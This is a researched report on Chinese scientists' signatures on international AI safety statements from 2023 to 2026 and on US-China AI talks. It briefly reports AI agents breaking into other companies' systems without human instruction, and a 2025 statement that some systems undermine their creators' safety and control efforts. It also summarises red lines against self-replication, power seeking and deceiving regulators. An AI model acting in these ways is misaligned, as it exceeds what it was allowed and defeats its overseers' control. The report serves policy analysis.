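# Chinese scientists in international AI safety statements and the prospects for US-China cooperation on AI risk

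## The scientists, the institutions and the risks at issue

In April 2026 Chinese and Western scientists met for three days at the Royal Society in London and signed a joint warning about attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series these four founded in October 2023. The signatories asked governments, above all those of the US and China, to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang founded, contains the full text in Chinese and English.

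A month later the American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The timing doesn't show that the scientists brought the talks about. It is unclear whether anyone who governs China listens to Yao and Zhang, or whether the Chinese companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) will act on what professors sign. Washington and Beijing compete over chips and models, so each has reasons not to hold back alone. Neither has an obvious way to check the other's promises.

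### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm or commit a crime. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives this definition in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey whose contributors include Yao and Zhang. Misuse includes fraud with faked video, but the scientists worry about the most severe cases, in which an attacker shuts down hospitals or releases an engineered pathogen.

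In May 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group announced that it had found an exploit that criminals had developed with AI, which used a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them, according to The Telegraph India's *Five Eyes rings AI cyber war alarm as autonomous attacks near*. A shortage of skill used to limit such attacks, but two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders in April that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that once needed rare expertise.

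Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* that no human had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models. These cases were not loss of control, because the companies could still switch their systems off, but they show how it might begin, with a system acting outside the limits its developers meant to set.

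Researchers disagree about how significant the incidents are. About 400 scientists, including Bengio, responded in October with an open letter calling for strict isolation of such models and an international body to oversee it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as a sign of existential risk, according to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

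Misuse and loss of control pose different problems for diplomats. A government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens can ask its rival for help without admitting anything about its own laboratories. Loss of control would start inside those laboratories, and preventing it might mean slowing them down. The IDAIS scientists named both dangers in one sentence of their 2024 Venice statement, which Futurism quoted. In London they wrote almost entirely about misuse, and only by "non-state actors", which leaves out what the two governments might do to each other with the same tools. Western cyber officials have addressed that threat. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-built attacks by adversaries, a word that The Telegraph India says most readers took to include Russia and China.

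### The Chinese signatories

Five people recur on the Chinese side of these statements, and only three of them are scientists in the usual sense.

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), China's only Turing Award winner, is the best known of the Chinese scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (June 2026) lists him as dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of Artificial Intelligence. The institute runs the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme that supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that Xi Jinping has written Yao a public letter of praise, but its profile of him mentions no seat on a government body. Yao speaks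 as bluntly in China as he does abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he told the audience that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

Zhang Ya-Qin worked at Microsoft and was president of the Chinese search company Baidu before he became a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of AIR. The university still listed him under both titles in June 2026. The label "Chinese scientist" needs some care in his case because he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and, according to an annual report from Tsinghua AIR, received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, the state's highest honour for foreign experts.

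Xue Lan, a public policy scholar with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, has the closest working ties to the government. He is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, an international master's programme. The college's undated biography, *薛 澜*, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) confirms the committee post as of July 2026. The undated page is the better evidence for the counsellorship, though Singer and colleagues also describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. The committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021, when Xue was chair, it published ethical norms that included a demand for human control over AI at all times.

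Xue also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). On 30 April 2026 he spoke on Capitol Hill at a public meeting on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. He told Sanders that international efforts so far were fragmented and not very effective. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) prints his answers. Three months after the meeting, the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published an interview with him on the risks of AI, and Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, presented the interview to English readers.

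Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and president of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), spoke at the same meeting in Washington. Beijing-AISI serves the city of Beijing, not the central government. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a board member of the national committee that Xue chairs. He has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and in 2023 he warned the Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, with a People's Daily commentator. The interview appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that advised going slowly.

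Fu Ying is a diplomat who served as vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and then head of the foreign affairs committee of the national legislature, according to the note to her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She no longer holds any of those offices and is now founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019 and has signed three of the earlier IDAIS statements.

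All five except Zeng work at Tsinghua. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) points out that Yao, Xue and Zeng are also among the leaders of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes. Their signatures are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence about what Chinese researchers think. The concentration may give them better access to policymakers, though. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior Party figures, and university presidents there are generally Party officials. Tsinghua publicised the London statement in both languages, including its passage on loss of control, which a state university would be unlikely to do if the leadership disapproved of the subject. This is evidence that the leadership permits such statements, but it does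 not show that the signatories influence policy.

### Who decides

None of the five holds an office that decides AI policy. The Communist Party leadership, under Xi, sets its direction. At the Third Plenum, a Party meeting in July 2024, the leadership adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, turns such goals into plans and regulations, and its ministries both promote and oversee AI.

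The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission on internet affairs. Together with other agencies, it issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require providers to assess the security of their services. Singer and colleagues find that these assessments mainly cover politically sensitive content. The regulator therefore has experience in making companies test their models, but little of that testing concerns the dangers Yao talks about.

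The Foreign Ministry presents the leadership's positions abroad. In July 2026 Xi set out China's position on AI in a speech in Shanghai, and an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, then explained it at a high-level meeting there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Party and state posts overlap at the top. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told two American visitors in October that AI must remain under human control. Wang also belongs to the Party's Political Bureau, so he was speaking as a member of the leadership as well as its envoy.

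In the US, the White House sets policy through executive orders and direct dealings with companies. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, then lifted the block in October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the new dialogue with China might include protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

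The Department of Commerce runs export controls, the rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing services. In June 2026 its secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that export restrictions also applied to two of the company's newest models. Commerce also houses the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Chinese negotiator may therefore hear about shared dangers from one department while another tightens the restrictions. Congress could pass laws binding all of them, but the event where Xue and Zeng spoke was only a public meeting that one senator had called.

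### What a promise binds, and whom

A scientist's signature commits only that scientist. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on its steering committee, states that contributors speak in their individual capacities and that their organisations may hold different views. The same applies to signatories who run companies. When Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the 2024 IDAIS statement in Beijing, Zhipu took on no obligation.

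A company's pledge goes further because the company controls the models involved. Xue told Sanders that leading Chinese developers had signed updated voluntary safety commitments at the 2025 World AI Conference. In September 2026, six American companies signed an accord at the White House that was also voluntary and had no formal enforcement mechanism. A company can drop a voluntary pledge when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

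Only a government can impose rules on every AI developer in its territory. But its commitments to other governments vary greatly in how binding they are. A treaty creates legal duties, while a summit announcement is a political promise that the next leader may ignore. An agreement to hold talks, such as the one of May 2026, commits the two sides only to meeting.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, or official dialogue. These include the official US-China talks on AI. The American side has planned the first session under the talks' new name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", for November 2026. Track 2, or unofficial dialogue, is between private experts, who can explore proposals that neither government has approved but cannot make promises on a government's behalf. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and international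 security since October 2019. Track 1.5 is between the two, with officials attending unofficially. IDAIS is a meeting of private experts, although its scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials after the 2024 session in Beijing.

The same people move between these settings. In January, CISS (2026) hosted a forum on AI and security that brought together civilian academics and scholars from the National Defense University, which belongs to the Chinese military. In June, a CISS delegation in Geneva took part in UN consultations on military AI and in Track 2 dialogues within the same week. A former vice foreign minister is a well-informed partner in such talks, but her American counterparts cannot tell from the setting alone whether a proposal is her own or one that Beijing wants to test.

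## What Chinese scientists have signed since 2023

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have issued a statement after each of their five meetings, and Chinese scientists have signed at least four appeals from other organisers since 2023. Over that time, the signatories came to think the world had less time to prepare. In October 2023 they thought AI might threaten human survival within decades, and by April 2026 they expected that people with very few resources would have hacking tools previously limited to states within a year.

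### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Nineteen people signed the first statement at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. FAR.AI, the AI safety non-profit that organised the meeting, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it wanted the meeting to help prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains the full text in English and Chinese.

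The signatories thought AI systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and they saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They also raised the less discussed possibility that AI systems could destabilise existing institutions even when they do exactly what their designers intend.

They mostly asked for domestic regulation. They wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track accidents and require independent audits. The signatories wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to put at least the same share into safety research at universities and non-profits. They also proposed red lines, or capabilities and behaviours that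 AI systems should never be allowed to have or show, but did not say what these should be. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. This is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model's trained parameters, because no one can recall those copies.

Only four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. Xue Lan and Fu Ying had not yet joined. No one running a Chinese AI company signed, nor did anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

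### The Beijing red lines, March 2024

The scientists drew the lines five months later, on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing that BAAI hosted with the Safe AI Forum, the organisation that now runs the series. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five prohibitions:

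- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should never be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: a system should never "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor should it breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
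- Cyberattacks: a system should never be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: a system should never be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and said they would build on it at later meetings.

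The red line on deception covers only consistent deception about the other four lines, so a chatbot that lies about whether it has finished a task does not cross it. The line on cyberattacks excludes hacking tools that need a person to direct them. The line on self-improvement requires both human approval and human assistance, so a system that improved itself with permission but without help would still cross it. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own announcement, omits nearly all of these qualifications and describes a ban on systems that can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, so someone who reads only the announcement will think the scientists asked for more than they did.

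The text would also be hard for a regulator to apply, because it sets no thresholds for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The scientists acknowledged this problem and asked for ways to test each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. They wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

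Their plan for enforcement went well beyond the Ditchley statement. Governments would register training runs as well as finished models. National regulators would adopt matching rules, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules, which amounts to a trade sanction on countries with weak rules. New multilateral institutions would have enforcement powers. The signatories also repeated the demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

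FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists thirteen signatories from Chinese institutions. The university signatories were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, and Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment laboratory at Peking University. Zeng signed from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BAAI's founding chairman, current chairman and director also signed, as did the former diplomat Fu Ying. The four from business were Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.ai, was one of the chief executives who, along with senior officials, met the scientists on the second day, but he is not listed as a signatory. The list also includes no one from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu.

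### Venice and Shanghai

The September 2024 meeting in Venice dealt with how to enforce the red lines. Its participants expected highly capable AI in the coming decades but thought it could arrive very soon, so they believed governments could not wait to find out. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) summarises three proposals.

The most urgent proposal was a set of international agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and making contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, warning signs that would trigger a response. Under the second proposal, developers in each country would have to present a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe, before releasing a model that exceeded certain thresholds. Independent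 auditors would check these assurances, and monitoring would continue after release. The third proposal was for research into ways for states to check safety claims by developers and possibly by other states. The participants wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund this work so that it would be independent and credible.

They described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits everyone whoever pays for it. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) explains that, in practice, this means states should treat safety as a separate area for academic and technical cooperation. Two rivals could accept that while still competing elsewhere. Futurism called the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about.

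At least eleven people from Chinese institutions signed the Venice statement. Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Yang Yaodong signed again, as did Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI. He Tianxing of Tsinghua signed for the first time, along with two researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The only Chinese signatory from a company was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor. Zhang Ya-Qin convened the meeting with Yao, Bengio and Russell. FAR.AI labels him a signatory, but the IDAIS list under the statement leaves him out.

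The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. The scientists, who by then had experimental evidence, wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave case studies. According to FAR.AI's summary, they wanted developers to be required to test their models rigorously, let people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They also called on the international community to agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and on researchers to work on systems that are safe by design instead of adding safeguards to finished ones.

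The important addition is "verifiable," because the Shanghai signatories wanted red lines that outsiders could check. A government can agree to a rule against power seeking without anyone being able to tell whether it complies.

IDAIS lists fifteen signatories from Chinese institutions, more than at any earlier meeting. Two of them work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry: Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying. Both also chair working groups in the AI Industry Alliance, which brings together Chinese AI companies. They are closer to government than any professor on the list, though they too signed only for themselves. Tian Tian signed again, and so did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. No one from Zhipu, ByteDance or BAAI is on the list, and neither is Zeng Yi. Zhou Bowen,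 who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but did not sign the statement, although two of his researchers did.

### London, April 2026

The London statement of 17–19 April 2026 is the most detailed of those whose full texts are public in both languages. The signatories argue that AI makes it easier for malicious groups to do harm and increases the harm they can do. They put cyberattacks first because that danger is the most immediate.

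They write that frontier systems already finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. From this they predict that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by the spring of 2027. They think some damage is likely whatever governments do, because preparation has lagged, but that urgent action can still prevent society-wide damage.

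This forecast is more useful than a warning about "our lifetimes" because it has a date and can be proved wrong. The evidence so far is partial. Criminals used AI to help build the exploit that Google announced in May, but that doesn't show that people with minimal skills can do what a state's hackers do. The forecast is also harder to prove wrong because it doesn't specify which "certain" capabilities it covers.

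The signatories' most far-reaching request is for governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of hacking ability for new models. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo tests before release, and the developer would have to hold it back if the results warranted it. They want these rules established "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They don't define the compact, and since they want both governments and developers to set the thresholds, it could be a contract or a national law as easily as a treaty between the US and China. Any of these would bind companies more firmly than the pledges that Chinese and American developers have signed so far.

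During the delay, developers would give trusted defenders early access to repair the flaws the model had found. Users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. The signatories also ask governments to strengthen critical infrastructure and build their own capacity to test models for hacking ability. They say the leading AI countries should share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and they would welcome work between developers and Interpol. In the longer run, they want public money to fund replacing old systems and rewriting software in programming languages that rule out common security flaws.

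The scientists see the same pattern in biology, but developing more slowly. They write that within two years, frontier systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. As of mid-2025, the systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, though the scientists do not say that a novice can now build a pathogen. They ask for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids as an immediate priority. They also want tiered oversight, like the safety levels of biological laboratories, with authorities testing risky systems early "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

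Both halves discuss open-weight models. The signatories write that delays matter most for these models because their release is irreversible. Safeguards inside them are fragile, and users routinely bypass them. One of the few remaining options is to remove dangerous biological material from the data before training, which the signatories say would gain time but would not last as a solution on its own. They do not call for a ban on open-weight releases. Still, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin made a real concession by signing these passages, since DeepSeek, Zhipu and other leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

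The signatories also say that the leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility for coordination. The Ditchley and Beijing texts had not named any country.

Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as its signatories. This is not enough evidence to conclude that Xue, Fu or the company heads did not sign.

### The English and Chinese texts

Tsinghua AIR calls the English text of the London statement the original and the Chinese text the official translation. The two texts differ in three places that a suspicious reader might treat as significant.

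The closing appeal refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake" in English, but the Chinese version refers to economic risks of up to hundreds of billions of dollars and to tens of millions of lives. The Chinese version thus lowers the economic figure roughly tenfold and raises the number of lives by about the same factor. This is probably a translation error, because Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, where English uses thousands and millions. A translator trying to play down the danger would be unlikely to raise the death toll.

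The central recommendation also differs. In the English version, states should recognise a common threat and "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone. In the Chinese version, they should commit to working together to prevent the threat. This wording fits Beijing's preference for the language of cooperation, but it adds no new demand, since the English version also calls for coordinated action and gives the US and China special responsibility for it. Tsinghua's English news item also uses the phrase "coordinated prevention efforts".

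The footnote defines non-state actors differently in English and Chinese, which might have legal consequences if anyone copied it into an agreement. In English the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese it means actors without government authorisation, with motives such as ideology or profit. A private hacking gang that works secretly for a state could therefore fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Two governments that accuse each other of using such gangs would have to settle whether the term covers them. The scientists probably weren't thinking of such gangs, since both versions refer to actors ranging from terrorist groups to lone individuals.

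There are also smaller differences, with the Chinese wording sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than the English. Some damage is "now likely" in English and "hard to avoid" in Chinese, but significant damage in the coming year is "likely" in English and only possible in Chinese. In the Ditchley statement, AI "may pose" an existential risk in English and *will* pose one in Chinese. These differences look like ordinary loose translation and show no sign of an effort to soften the message in China. The Chinese text includes all the most politically significant passages, on the legal compact, irreversible open-weight releases, and the duty of the US and China.

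### Appeals from other organisers

Some Chinese scientists signed the best-known warning about AI before the first IDAIS meeting. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three people from China among the more than 370 who signed at the launch: Zhang Ya-Qin, his Tsinghua colleague Zhan Xianyuan, and Zeng Yi. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Zhang and Zeng together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of TechNode's three was the head of a Chinese company. The statement contained no specific proposals, so signing it showed only that a person took the danger seriously.

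A year later Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a policy article in *Science*, with 21 others, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Co-authors take more responsibility for the details of an argument than signatories do. The article repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety. It also urged governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt development if the systems showed worrying capabilities.

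In 2025 Yao and Zeng signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, published with an international forum on AI and biology. Its signatories warned that AI could make biological weapons both easier to build and more harmful, the same two dangers as in the London statement. They thought it could be feasible within a few years to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. They asked governments, companies and scientists in general terms to develop safeguards together. The other Chinese signatories were Zhang Weiwen, of Tianjin University's centre for biosafety strategy, and Brian Tse, founder of the consultancy Concordia AI. Zhang Weiwen is one of the few signatories of any of these statements who comes from the field at risk rather than from AI.

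The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, calls on governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier to sign than the Beijing statement. It drew broad support, and Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng all signed. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang Jie of Zhipu, Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhan Xianyuan, Brian Tse and Liang Zheng, a vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua.

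Both individuals and organisations could sign this appeal. BAAI, Beijing-AISI and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai) signed as organisations. An organisation's signature goes further than a chief executive's personal one, though it creates no legal duty. OpenAI's chief scientist signed as an individual, but no major American developer is on the list of organisations.

The most radical demand is in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a month later, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Yao and Zhang Peng among the signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right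 Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin.

Zhang Peng's signature stands out because he runs a company that has continued to build frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight leading developers, five American and three Chinese, and found that he was the only signatory among their leaders. Fifteen staff members from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no signatories.

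### Advising on a report

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report surveyed research and made no policy recommendations, so their role in it should not be counted as another demand. Senior advisers commented on a draft, which the writers were free to change or leave as it was. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. Yao and Zhang's participation shows that they thought the exercise worth their time, but it does not commit them to the report's findings or to any policy.

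Unlike the statements, the report had some involvement from the Chinese government, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. China, along with more than 30 other countries and international organisations, nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel, but the government did not endorse the result. Chinese developers were absent here too, as the companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft but none from China.

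The *Singapore Consensus 2026* is more a research agenda than a demand on governments. Its steering committee included Xue, Yao and Zhang, and the paper also lists Hu Naying of CAICT, one of the Shanghai signatories.

### How the demands changed

The table includes only people who work at institutions in China.

| Date | Text | Main demand | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Make extinction risk a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan, Zeng Yi |
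| October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley Park | Registration, audits, red lines with shutdown | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Five red lines, with market access tied to compliance | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Edward Tian |
| May 2024 | *Science* article | A third of research budgets for safety; powers to license and halt development | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi (as authors) |
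| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Emergency agreements, safety cases, research on verification | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao, Tang Jie; Zhang Ya-Qin on FAR.AI's list only |
| 2025 | AI and biosecurity | Joint work on safeguards | Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Weiwen, Brian Tse |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Safety tests, verifiable red lines, an international body | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Xu Wei, He Tianxing, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Zhu Yibo, Tian Tian, Brian Tse |
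| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Zhan Xianyuan, Liang Zheng, Brian Tse, among others |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng, among others |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | None | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin (advisers); Kwan Yee Ng (writer) |
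| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Legal compact on testing and delayed release | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, possibly others |

The IDAIS demands first grew and then narrowed. Between Ditchley and Shanghai, the scientists moved from rules that each country could adopt alone to agreements between countries, and then to a body that would help check whether everyone kept to them. In London they no longer asked for such a body, for compulsory registration or for the fixed share of research budgets, and they didn't mention red lines. The last omission is odd, because AI had by then moved closer to some of the red lines set in Beijing. The London signatories reported that models gave "substantial" help with virology protocols, but they did not say whether this came near the line on weapons.

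The text may be narrower because they chose a threat that two hostile governments could agree on without discussing their own laboratories, or simply because cyberattacks had become urgent. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had probably not become less worried about loss of control, since both had signed the call to ban superintelligence six months earlier.

The Chinese signatories changed less from one statement to the next than the demands did. Yao is the only one confirmed to have signed all five IDAIS statements. Four Chinese signatories in Beijing, one in Venice and two in Shanghai came from business, but no one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed at any of the first four meetings.

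## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The scientists wanted governments to register models, audit developers and eventually join a legal compact. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to much less. From November 2023 to early December 2026, they endorsed several statements about AI, held two confirmed rounds of official talks on it, and promised a direct channel for serious AI incidents. There is no public sign that the channel is operating yet.

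A working mechanism needs assigned staff, an agreed procedure and some record of use, not just a statement or a meeting. Officials and commentators often call talks a "mechanism" after only one meeting, so the word alone is weak evidence that a working one exists.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, soon after the scientists met at Ditchley Park, the US and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It mentions both intentional misuse and problems of control, so the two governments acknowledged the same dangers that the scientists emphasise. The signatories mainly agreed to study the risks together while each made its own policy, and the declaration set no limits on developers.

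Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. Fudan University describes this as a consensus on a "dialogue mechanism", but the two sides held only one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

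Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This too was a statement, with no means of checking compliance. It covers the decision but not the warning systems that inform it, so a president who acted on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles would still be keeping to it. It is still the clearest pledge the two countries have made on AI and weapons, because both governments included it in their own summaries of the meeting.

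### Summits, UN resolutions and military conferences

The two governments have often signed different texts at the larger international meetings. At the Seoul AI summit, a week after the Geneva talks, the US signed the ministerial statement and China, which attended, did not. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US refused, with Vice President JD Vance warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Both endorsed the voluntary declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

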